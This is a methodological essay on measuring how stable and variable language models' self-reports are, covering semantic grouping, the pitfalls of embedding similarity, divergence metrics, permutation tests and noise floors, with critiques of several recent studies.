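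The tests of the method used five sets of short factual questions and four models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by current standards. The method came first or tied for first in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Many margins were slight. For example, with one Falcon model on trivia questions, the method scored 0.796 and ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.791, each with a spread of 0.02.

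Three features make these gains hard to transfer to self-reports. Raveendran and colleagues tuned their thresholds to separate right answers from wrong ones, and questions about feelings have no answer key to tune on. The entropy calculation needs token probabilities, although an analyst could substitute the share of replies in each group. Most seriously, the method starts its search at two groups and uses a single group only if the embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded denials would therefore fall into at least two groups, and if each reply had equal weight, their entropy would be at least 0.33 nats. This does little harm when ranking factual questions by risk, but it could hide the difference between a stock answer and a varied one.

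### Checking a grouping on self-reports

Since all these tests used factual questions or artificial sentences, a self-report study needs its own check. The sample for this check should include replies from every condition and enough hedges, even if hedges are rare in the full data. Two people should sort it by hand, independently and without seeing the program's groups. If they often disagree about where "I can't know" belongs, there is no agreed answer to judge the program against, and the labels need clearer definitions.

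The grouping needs its own validation, even when another part of the analysis has been validated. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, used semantic entropy to study how confident models are in their answers to medical questions, and had GPT-5-mini group the open-ended answers. They reviewed the groups by hand, but their kappa of 0.78 measures how well GPT-5-mini agreed with a clinician about which answers were correct, not about how to group them.

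Agreement on pairs needs a correction for chance, just as agreement between runs does. Suppose the answers to wording 1 in set B had been free text. A program that put all 20 in one group would agree with the reader on 81% of pairs, but Cohen's kappa, computed from the same-or-different judgments on all pairs, would be 0. Statisticians call this kappa the adjusted Rand index.

The six-reply example uses the reader's stances as the standard. When reply 1 comes first, the strict rule has a pair agreement of 0.73 and a kappa of 0.19, while the loose rule has 0.87 and 0.71. But when reply 3 comes first, the loose rule's kappa drops to 0.08, so a researcher who checked only one order could approve a bad method or reject a usable one.

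The comparison between conditions may matter more than any single entropy. If a system prompt makes a model write longer replies, the model may add more reasons and qualifications, and under a strict rule each addition can start a new group. The entropy then rises even if the stance never changes. Reporting the result under a strict rule, a loose rule and a grouping by stance shows whether the difference between conditions depends on the rule. Scoring the hand-labelled sample separately for each condition shows whether the program makes more mistakes in one of them.

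## Does embedding similarity measure meaning or style?

Grouping replies by meaning requires deciding whether two replies mean the same thing. Embedding similarity avoids that decision by giving each pair of replies a score that takes little compute to calculate. The score depends on meaning, but also on wording, length and the embedding model used.

### Cosine similarity

An encoder is a program that turns a text into an embedding, often a list of 768 numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of related texts until related texts get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists a and b, cosine similarity is

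cos(a, b) = Σ_k a_k b_k / (√Σ_k a_k² × √Σ_k b_k²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies to a question.

This average mixes the model's behaviour with properties of the encoder. Suppose two replies with the same stance have an average cosine of w, two replies with different stances have an average of b, and A is the share of pairs with the same stance. Then

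mean pairwise similarity = b + (w − b) × A

In set B, A is 0.81 under wording 1 and 0.52 under wording 2. If those answers had been free text, two invented encoders could give these results:

| Encoder (invented) | w | b | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With encoder Q, both sets of replies look very stable, and the difference between the wordings almost disappears.

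### Why the scale has no fixed zero

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0, typically within about 0.04 for 768-dimensional embeddings. Real encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow part of the space. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average cosines between random Turkish sentences ranging from 0.78 to 0.98 across four encoders that had not yet been tuned for comparing texts.

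Tuning an encoder for similarity helps, but cosine levels still vary between encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six widely used encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across encoders. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

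Fixed cut-offs for cosine similarity are therefore unreliable. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had four models answer 44 questions about a research paper. They treated a cosine of 0.8 or more as close equivalence and one below 0.6 as dispersion. The models' answers to the same question had an average cosine of 0.586, and 52.3% of the questions fell below 0.6. Another encoder might have scored most of the same answers at 0.8 or more. Siebers and Frantz describe cosine as only a coarse indicator of overlap in topic.

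Comparing two conditions with the same encoder is safer, because Tacheny's encoders mostly agreed with people about which pairs were more similar. But even an encoder that orders every pair correctly can order the averages incorrectly. Suppose every pair in condition 1 has a cosine of 0.80, while half the pairs in condition 2 have 0.70 and half have 0.88. If people rate pairs with cosines of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, condition 2 has the higher average rating (0.4 against 0.3) but the lower average cosine (0.79 against 0.80).

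Replacing cosine with another formula helps only for some encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 formulas on 19 encoders. In nine, a few directions accounted for much of the variation between texts. For these, a formula that compares the rank order of the numbers in each embedding matched human labels better than cosine, by about 0.05 in rank correlation. For the other ten, which included most of the encoders tuned for similarity, no formula was noticeably better than cosine.

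### Are reports of experience less stable than other answers?

Balani and Panda asked a Gemini model 12 questions, 30 times each at temperature 0.7, to compare the stability of its answers across three kinds of question. Four questions were about the model's subjective experience, four were open philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, and four had checkable answers, such as a proof that the square root of two is irrational. A language model reduced each answer to a short claim, which Balani and Panda embedded with an encoder from the Sentence-BERT family. They defined a question's instability as one minus the mean cosine similarity of the 435 pairs formed by its 30 claims.

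| Group | Instability of each question | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective experience | 0.384, 0.383, 0.295, 0.309 | 0.343 |
| Open philosophy | 0.181, 0.197, 0.197, 0.195 | 0.192 |
| Checkable | 0.064, 0.063, 0.187, 0.107 | 0.105 |

According to the paper's conclusion, no two groups overlap, but in its table a checkable question about a piece of code has an instability of 0.187, higher than the 0.181 for the philosophical question about free will. The difference between the philosophical and checkable groups is also not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

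The experience group's instability values do lie above those of both other groups. Balani and Panda's main test correctly treats the 12 questions, rather than the 360 answers, as the observations. If the labels "experience" and "philosophy" had nothing to do with instability, the four highest of the eight values would all fall in the same group with probability 2/70 (about 0.03). That is reasonable evidence that these eight questions differ by group, but four questions per group is a weak basis for a claim about self-reports in general.

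The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Before each experience question, the model replied to an induction prompt that told it to attend to its own processing, taken from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The question followed in the same conversation, so each experience question was asked after 30 different replies. The philosophical questions had no such first turn, and each was asked with the same prompt every time. The random first reply could account for some of the extra instability.

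The paper's title attributes the instability to the induction, but the study used experience questions only with the induction and philosophical questions only without it. A better design would include both kinds of question after the induction, after an unrelated writing task, and with no earlier turn.

The compression step also differed between question types. It extracted a stance and a reason for the experience and philosophical questions, and a conclusion and a method for the checkable questions. Any words that a template puts into every claim raise the cosine similarities, possibly by different amounts for the two templates.

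The checkable group also shows roughly how much instability can arise without any change of position. The model answered all four questions correctly in all 30 runs, yet the code question had an instability of 0.187. That instability must come from differences in how the claims described the method or worded the conclusion. A model that took the same position on free will 30 times could easily produce 0.181 in the same way, and the experience questions might have produced 30 affirmations with 30 different descriptions. Balani and Panda acknowledge that cosine separates paraphrases from changes of stance less well than a method based on entailment. The compression step had already extracted a stance from each answer to these two groups of questions, so the entropy of the stances would have been a more direct measure, but the paper does not report it. The paper also covers only one model family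 and one temperature.

### Do different models describe the same state?

Berg and colleagues used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to argue that reports of experience converge. In their third experiment, seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models described their current state in exactly five adjectives, 20 times under each of four conditions. In the first condition, the model had just followed the induction prompt, which tells it to focus on focus itself, keep to the present state, feed its output back into its input and remain disciplined. In the three control conditions, the model had written about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness or received no first prompt.

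| Condition | Mean cosine | Words shared by two models' example lists |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.657 | 1.5 |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 1.8 |
| No first prompt | 0.603 | 1.8 |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 1.4 |

Berg and colleagues print one example list for each model and condition. The last column is a count from those lists, averaged over the 21 pairs of models.

Balani and Panda also measured a mean cosine of 0.657 (1 − 0.343) for their experience questions, where it was evidence of instability. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different encoders and texts, and each compared its cosines with its own controls.

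The gap between the induction condition and the history control is 0.029, or about 0.23 standard deviations of the pair similarities, based on the published t statistic. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair from the induction condition is more similar than a random pair from the history condition about 57% of the time. For the consciousness control, the figure is about 65%. The p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵ for the history comparison greatly overstates the certainty of the gap, because the test treated 9,591 pairs as independent although they come from only about 140 answers.

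The pair counts also show that the averages include pairs of answers from the same model. With 20 answers from each of seven models, these make up about 14% of all pairs. If induction made each model repeat its own adjectives more often, the average would rise without any convergence between models. For this to explain the whole gap with the history control, same-model pairs would have to be about 0.21 more similar under induction, which is possible. For the consciousness control, they would have to be 0.51 more similar, which is implausible. Averaging only over pairs from different model families would settle whether this effect explains the gaps. The pair counts correspond to 139, 132, 160 and 147 answers, in the order of the table, although the design should give 140 each time.

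Shared vocabulary could explain some of the similarity. In the example lists, 13 of the 35 adjectives produced after induction repeat a word from the prompt: "present", "focused", "disciplined" or "self-referential". Six of the seven models wrote "present". But in the history lists, 17 of 35 adjectives repeat a word from that condition's prompt, and pairs of models share slightly more words than they do after induction. If the examples are typical, identical words do not explain why the induction condition scores highest.

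Near-synonyms are a more likely explanation for the clustering. The induction lists contain "attentive", "concentrated", "focused" and "alert", which an encoder places close together. They all describe the activity the prompt asks for. Seven models could describe the same unusual instruction in similar terms without sharing an internal state, so the clustering is weak evidence for the "attractor state" that Berg and colleagues propose. A useful control would keep the vocabulary and remove the self-reference, for example by telling the model to focus on the sound of a bell, stay in the present and remain disciplined. If the adjectives from the control clustered as tightly, self-reference would not be the cause.

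### How style can outweigh stance

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, give a simple account of the problem. Imagine that an embedding consists of a part c, which carries what the researcher wants to measure, and a part z, which carries everything else, such as topic, length and register (how formal or technical the language is). Then

cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

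where c₁·c₂ is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose z is three times as long as c. Two replies with opposite stances and the same style have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two replies with the same stance and unrelated styles have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1.

Embedding similarity can depend more on wording and length than on facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested a small encoder on 8,327 texts, comparing each with a near-copy that changed one fact and a rewrite that kept the facts but was, on average, about five times as long. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The near-copy scored higher than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases, and longer rewrites tended to score lower. Retraining the encoder on such examples reduced this rate to about 71%, but made the encoder worse at recognising when one sentence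 follows from another.

A system prompt that makes a model more talkative could lower the similarity of its replies even if the model denies having feelings every time. Stock openings raise the similarity, because two replies that both begin "As an AI language model, I do not have" share much of their text even if one ends in a flat denial and the other says the question is open. Topic words also raise it, because all the replies to one question are about the same thing. Compressing replies into short claims, as Balani and Panda did, removes much of the difference in length and openings but leaves differences in how the reason is worded.

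Negation is a particular problem for self-reports, because "I do have feelings" and "I do not have feelings" differ by one word. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine encoders scored this sentence as more similar to its negation than to a close paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two as equally similar. The encoders did better across a larger set, where they scored the paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time when people had rated the original and paraphrase as nearly equivalent.

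A single word changes the embedding even less in a long text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a sentence of about 40 words gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.96 for a harmless change of two words.

Hedges cause similar errors. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others:

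| Compared sentence | Standard encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic agreement ("There is no doubt that …") | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| A hedge (the evidence is too weak to be sure) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| A contradiction ("Global warming is a hoax") | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The standard encoder places the contradiction closest. After Truong and colleagues retrained it on negated and hedged sentences, it put the three sentences in a sensible order. Its average score rose from 32 to 54 on four negation tests and fell from 58.8 to 57.1 on 56 general tests. Encoders retrained this way are a better starting point for self-reports, but they still need testing on the replies being studied.

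### Checking an encoder on self-reports

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows why the choice of test pairs matters. Frias built pairs of instructions that varied in whether they required the same decision and whether they used similar wording. Frias then measured the probability that a pair with the same decision has a higher cosine similarity than a pair with opposite decisions, where 0.5 is chance.

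Frias compared reversed instructions in similar wording with faithful restatements in different wording. The probability that the restatement scored as more similar to the original than the reversal did was 0 in 13 of 18 tests. When wording was held equal, the probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. On the hardest contrast, between reversals and paraphrases that both kept most of the original words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Encoders can therefore detect a reversal, but differences in wording easily hide it. The test set had ten pairs of each kind for each of two tasks, and only one person labelled it.

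The same design works for self-reports:

1. Take replies from every condition in the study and label their stance by hand.
2. Collect four kinds of pairs: same stance in similar wording, same stance in different wording, different stance in similar wording, and different stance in different wording.
3. Fill the gaps by editing real replies. Adding or removing "not" gives a different stance in similar wording. A rewrite at another length and in another register gives the same stance in different wording. A person should check that each edit has the intended stance.
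4. Compute the cosines and find how often a same-stance pair scores higher than a different-stance pair, first with wording held equal and then with the same stance in different wording against a different stance in similar wording.

Pairs that differ only by a hedge, such as "I do not" and "I may not", need their own category. Frias audited a deployed system that used a cosine cut-off to catch changes in meaning, and it missed all 56 changes. Its scores were less useful for detecting weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", than for detecting negation.

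Suppose the four averages come out as follows:

| Mean cosine (invented) | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same stance | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Different stance | 0.93 | 0.74 |

With this encoder, similarity falls by 0.03 to 0.04 when the stance differs and by 0.18 to 0.19 when the wording differs. If a new system prompt moved a tenth of the pairs from similar to different wording, mean similarity would fall by about 0.02, roughly as much as if the stance changed in half of the pairs. A small difference between conditions is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model changed its position.

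If the encoder separates stances well, the averages can convert the mean similarity into an estimate of how often two replies agree:

A = (mean pairwise similarity − b) / (w − b)

This assumes that the study's replies vary in style as much as the calibration pairs do. In the table, w is 0.87 and b is 0.835 if the two kinds of wording are equally common. The gap between w and b is so narrow that an error of 0.01 in the mean similarity changes A by 0.29. When the gap is this narrow, it is better to report the similarity as a measure of variation in wording and to measure stance with labels.

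Tacheny calibrated the six encoders by fitting a rising curve that converts each one's cosine into a human rating, which made their scores comparable. The conversion keeps pairs in the same order, so a negation that scored higher than a paraphrase still does afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting each text to remove the feature of interest while keeping its topic, then subtracting the score of the neutral version. For self-reports, this would mean subtracting the similarity of the two replies with their stances removed, provided the rewriting does not also change their style.

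A calibration may also not carry over to other texts. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common, then tested it on two other sets of texts. Its balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) was 0.750 on the project's own set and 0.533 on a set written in a separate session without access to the project's texts. A study with a new questionnaire, system prompt or model therefore needs new calibration pairs.

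## How can a shift in answers between two conditions be measured?

A divergence measures any change in a model's answers under a new wording, system prompt or model version. To interpret it, a researcher also needs to know its noise floor.

### Distances between shares of answers

Let p_k and q_k be the shares of answer k under two conditions, P and Q. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

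TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

In set B, the shares of "no", "unsure" and "yes" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under wording 1, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under wording 2. TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.20, so a fifth of the answers would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

When a model uses only two answers, TV equals the size of the change in either answer's share. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six current models choose a word to complete a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading invented answers from other participants. With ten participants, the group's word gained 49 percentage points on average if the model often gave that word unprompted, and nothing if the word was far in meaning from the model's favourite. The models almost never chose the two filler words, so TV was within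 0.02 of the size of the change in share in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons. The change in share is more informative here because it also has a direction.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under P than under Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence from wording 1 to wording 2 is 0.157 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the model answered "yes" twice under wording 2 and never under wording 1, so the formula divides by zero. The infinite value is weak evidence about the model, because 20 runs can easily miss a rare answer.

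The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For set B, M is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The two KL terms are 0.065 and 0.033, and their average, JS, is 0.049 nats. JS also equals the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the two conditions. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers JS to KL because JS is the same in both directions, never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats) and stays well-behaved when the distributions hardly overlap.

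Papers report JS on different scales. Set B's 0.049 nats is 0.071 bits, and some papers take the square root, which is 0.22 for the value in nats. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) gives a score of about 0.46 to a model that flips completely between two options. This matches the square root of the divergence in nats, although the paper's formula has no square root.

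### Ordered ratings

TV, KL and JS all ignore the order of the options. A model that moves from always answering 4 to always answering 5 gets a TV of 1, the same as a model that moves from 1 to 5. The Wasserstein distance counts how far the answers move. *ChronoCulture* (2026) computes it from F_p(j) and F_q(j), the shares of answers at or below option j:

W = Σ_j |F_p(j) − F_q(j)| × (a_(j+1) − a_j)

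Here a_j is the value of option j, and the sum stops at the second-highest option. Dividing by the length of the scale gives a number between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 then scores 0.25 and a move from 1 to 5 scores 1. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that TV is the special case in which every change of category counts equally.

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how much a model's ratings on a 44-item personality questionnaire shift when parts of the prompt change. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the total variation (TV) distance for unordered ones, which is a sensible general rule.

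The Wasserstein distance (W) doesn't distinguish a small change in every answer from a large change in a few. On a five-point scale, W is 1 if every answer rises by one point and also if a quarter of the answers jump from 1 to 5. W also depends on the spacing of the options, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution because the steps between categories may not be equal. In set B, placing "unsure" midway between "no" and "yes" gives a W of 0.3, or 0.15 after dividing by the scale length. But if the model says "unsure" to decline the question, that answer doesn't belong between "no" and "yes".

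### Free text

For free text, a researcher can embed the replies and compute the energy distance:

E = 2 × (mean distance between conditions) − (mean distance within condition 1) − (mean distance within condition 2)

If the condition makes no difference, replies from different conditions are about as far apart as replies from the same condition, and E is close to zero. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses E to compare 40 replies to an original prompt with 40 replies to an altered one, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity).

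When E is computed with cosine distance on embeddings of length 1, it equals the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so it misses any change that leaves the average where it was. Suppose half the replies in condition 1 have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while in condition 2 half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). The conditions have no reply in common, yet both averages are (0, 0) and E is 0. With ordinary straight-line distance, E is 0.83.

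A kernel distance works the same way with similarities instead of distances. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two replies are, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = (mean similarity within 1) + (mean similarity within 2) − 2 × (mean similarity between)

The simplest kernel is 1 for two replies in the same category and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares models by the tools they choose, shows that MMD² then reduces to Σ(p_k − q_k)², which is 0.06 in set B. Excluding the pairs that match a run with itself gives the pairwise agreements from the earlier sections, 0.81 and 0.52, and a between-wording agreement of 0.65, so MMD² falls to 0.03.

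The kernel determines which changes a test can find. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a provider serves the model it claims to, notes that a kernel based on exact matches can detect any difference with enough samples but may have little power with few. The paper also uses a kernel that counts how many positions in two texts differ. Distances between embeddings depend on how sensitive the encoder is to length and style, so a large energy distance may mean only that the replies became longer.

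### The noise floor

Suppose the two wordings in set B have the same true distribution. Two samples of 20 will still differ, and because JS cannot be negative, the chance differences do not cancel out. For K options and n runs per condition, JS averages about

(K − 1) / (4n)

For set B this floor is 2/80 = 0.025, about half of the observed 0.049. The formula follows from the tendency of entropy to be too low when estimated from a small sample. The bias is about (K − 1)/(2n) for each condition and half that for the pooled answers, because the pool is twice as large. The difference is (K − 1)/(4n). The floor falls to 0.005 with 100 runs per wording and rises to 0.075 for a seven-point rating with 20 runs.

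The likelihood-ratio test turns the comparison into a probability. With equal numbers of runs, its statistic is

G = 4n × JS

with JS in nats. For set B, G is 80 × 0.0494 = 3.95. If the true distributions are the same, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.14. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one comparison out of seven.

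The energy distance can have a floor too. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* includes each reply's zero distance to itself, which lowers the two within-condition averages. With 40 replies per prompt, the energy distance then averages 5% of the typical distance between two replies even when nothing has changed. Leaving out those pairs removes the floor.

### A permutation test, step by step

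The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when some answers occur only a few times, as "yes" does in set B. A permutation test doesn't need it:

1. Compute the divergence between the two conditions. In set B, JS is 0.049.
2. Put all the answers into one pool: 32 "no", 6 "unsure" and 2 "yes".
3. Shuffle the pool and deal 20 answers to each wording.
4. Compute JS for the shuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.
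6. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

For set B, the average shift over all possible shuffles is 0.032, somewhat above the approximate floor of 0.025. About 20% of shuffles give a shift at least as large as the observed 0.049, so p is 0.20. This shift is well within the range of chance.

The same test works for free text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect two sets of cosine similarities, one among replies to an original prompt and one between those replies and replies to an altered prompt. They then compute JS between the two sets. They shuffle the replies rather than the similarities, because similarities that share a reply are correlated.

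Rauba and colleagues asked nine models that are now old a health question with and without an assigned role. For GPT-4, the role "doctor" gave a divergence of 0.22, which was not significant, and "comedian" gave 0.32, which was significant (p < 0.001). Without the shuffles, 0.22 could have been mistaken for a real change. The noise floor also differs between models. The role "nurse" gave 0.24 for both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but only Gemma's was significant. Eight roles and nine models make 72 tests, of which three or four would fall below p = 0.05 even if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests. They also warn that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in the similarity scores.

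In a questionnaire, answers should be shuffled within each item, so that answers to different questions never mix. Pooling the items first can hide a change, because if one item moves from "yes" to "no" and another from "no" to "yes", the pooled shares can stay the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) shuffles within each prompt and sums energy distances over prompts to detect whether a provider has changed a model. If several answers come from one conversation, the shuffle has to move them as a group.

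### Mean, spread and commonest answer

A significant divergence can come from a change in the mean, spread or shape of a distribution, so a researcher has to examine each separately. *You've Changed* (2025), for example, detects modified models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which responds to all three.

The difference between the mean answers in two conditions shows whether the average rose or fell, but not whether the spread changed. Suppose a model rates a statement 3, 4 and 5 in 20%, 60% and 20% of runs, and under a new system prompt gives 2, 4 and 6 in the same proportions. The mean is still 4, but the standard deviation has doubled from 0.63 to 1.26, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.40.

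The most common answer can change after a small shift in the distribution of answers and stay the same after a large one. If "no" falls from 51% to 49% of yes/no answers, the most common answer changes, but the total variation distance (TV) is only 0.02. If "no" falls from 95% to 55%, the most common answer stays the same, but the TV is 0.40. Some studies report a flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the recorded answer changes. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) notes that this measure ignores shifts in confidence that leave the top answer in place.

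### A wellbeing scale under five irrelevant changes

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025, updated May 2026), Tagliabue and Dung tested whether models' reports of wellbeing stay stable under changes that should not matter. They adapted the 42-item Ryff scale, which covers six aspects of wellbeing, including autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. Models rated each statement from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree") in a fresh conversation. The researchers reverse-scored 21 items and added up the ratings, so totals can range from 42 to 294, with higher totals meaning greater wellbeing.

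Most models they tried refused to answer, in up to 80–100% of attempts. They kept four that cooperated: three Claude models and Hermes 3, which is based on Llama 3.1 70B. Each model completed the scale 20 times per condition at temperature 0.7. Besides the baseline, there were five altered prompts:

- an instruction to return the reply as a string in a code block
- an instruction to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol
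- an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word
- a fictional dialogue about self-doubt, which the model also had to rate for publication in a newspaper
- a system prompt telling the model to assume that it dislikes cats

The table gives the mean total for each condition, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Condition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
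| Baseline | 177.7 (4.8) | 170.3 (3.9) | 210.0 (6.8) | 160.7 (9.1) |
| Code block | 204.0 (4.5) | 190.6 (2.9) | 212.6 (4.8) | 165.2 (6.6) |
| Symbols | 194.1 (3.8) | 172.2 (5.0) | 194.4 (5.0) | 173.4 (8.1) |
| Flowers | 199.1 (3.5) | 175.0 (5.0) | too many refusals | 182.9 (11.6) |
| Dialogue | 198.7 (4.7) | 202.2 (6.9) | 253.1 (8.3) | 167.3 (10.1) |
| Cats | 195.5 (4.2) | 198.0 (6.3) | 235.7 (12.2) | 154.7 (6.4) |

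Of the 19 comparisons with a baseline, 16 were statistically significant. Repeated runs of Opus 4 usually fell within a few points of one another, but asking for a code block raised its average by 26 points. Differences between the six prompts account for about 82% of the variance in Opus 4's totals, according to the variance formulas for the ICC.

Tagliabue and Dung report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 5.7 for the code block. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, here the one across runs:

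d = (204.0 − 177.7) / 4.6 = 5.7

The denominator of d here reflects only the random choice of tokens at one fixed prompt, whereas in a study of people it would reflect how much people differ from one another. Lowering the temperature would usually shrink the denominator and raise d, even if the shift in the mean stayed the same.

Adding up 42 items inflates d further, because the shift grows in proportion to the number of items while independent noise grows only with its square root. For a typical single item, the shift is about 0.63 rating points and the noise about 0.71, so d is roughly 0.9. The code block moved Opus 4's total by about a tenth of the possible range. An item-by-item Wasserstein distance would show whether 26 items each moved by one point or whether four or five items flipped from one end of the scale to the other, which the totals can't show.

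Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scale does not track one stable state of wellbeing. But they find it notable that the model's answers were coherent within each condition, even though it rated each item without seeing its other answers. They suggest that this may require a stable internal reference point, and compare the effect to turning a radio dial slightly and getting a different but complete station. They also say that some of the effects may be statistical artefacts.

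Most of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Within a condition, the 20 runs are repeated draws from the same 42 answer distributions, so their totals agree closely. A new prompt produces new distributions, and the totals drawn from those agree just as closely.

A model can also easily pass the coherence check without a settled view of itself. The check requires the ratings in at least four of the six subscales to have a standard deviation below 2. A model that always answers 4, "neither agree nor disagree", has a standard deviation of zero and a total of 168. The baselines of Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 are all within ten points of 168, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that models trained to express uncertainty may drift towards the midpoint. An additional task might make such a model hedge less and describe itself more favourably, which could be tested by comparing the share of 4s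 under each prompt. A general drift towards agreement cannot explain the rise, because half the items are reverse-scored.

Opus 4's results seem to fall into two groups rather than many. All five altered prompts gave averages between 194 and 204, and only the bare prompt's average stood apart. Sonnet 3.7 doesn't fit this pattern, because its averages ranged from 194 to 253.

Tagliabue and Dung also found that every model scored higher in its single run at temperature zero than on average at 0.7. This can happen without any change in the model's answer probabilities at temperature 1. If those probabilities are 0.6 for rating an item 5 and 0.4 for rating it 3, the item contributes 5 at temperature zero but an average of 4.2 at temperature 1.

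### When a real difference is too small to matter

With enough runs, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "yes" replies rose from 0.870 to 0.948, and with 168,700 replies to each version, the p-value was practically zero. The full stops changed the answers, but this is not a meaningful finding about Fisher.

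One proposed null hypothesis is that the new question behaves like one of a set of questions the researcher considers equivalent. The test estimates the share of "yes" answers for several equivalent wordings, finds the one closest to the new question's share, and detects a change only if the gap exceeds a threshold. For the Fisher question, this greatly reduced false alarms from changes to full stops and still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". The formal guarantee required at least two million replies. The result also depends on which wordings the researcher accepts as equivalent, because a very varied set makes real changes hard to detect.

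A researcher can apply the idea without the guarantee by using the effects of a few irrelevant changes as a second noise floor. Suppose a study found that praising Opus 4 raised its wellbeing score by 15 points. With 20 runs per condition, a permutation test would give a tiny p-value. But the mathematical symbols, the least disruptive of Tagliabue and Dung's five changes, raised the score by 16.

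## How many questions, wordings and samples does a study need?

A researcher who can collect 360 answers could ask 12 questions 30 times each or 360 questions once each. The better choice depends on the claim the researcher wants to make and on how much the answers vary across questions, wordings and repeated samples.

### When 360 answers are 12 observations

Balani and Panda's study has 360 answers, 30 to each of 12 questions. For a claim about a kind of question, these count as only 12 observations, because 30 answers to one question are little evidence of how the model would answer another question of the same kind. Treating all 360 as independent would be pseudo-replication, which *GYROval*, following Hurlbert, describes as pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units.

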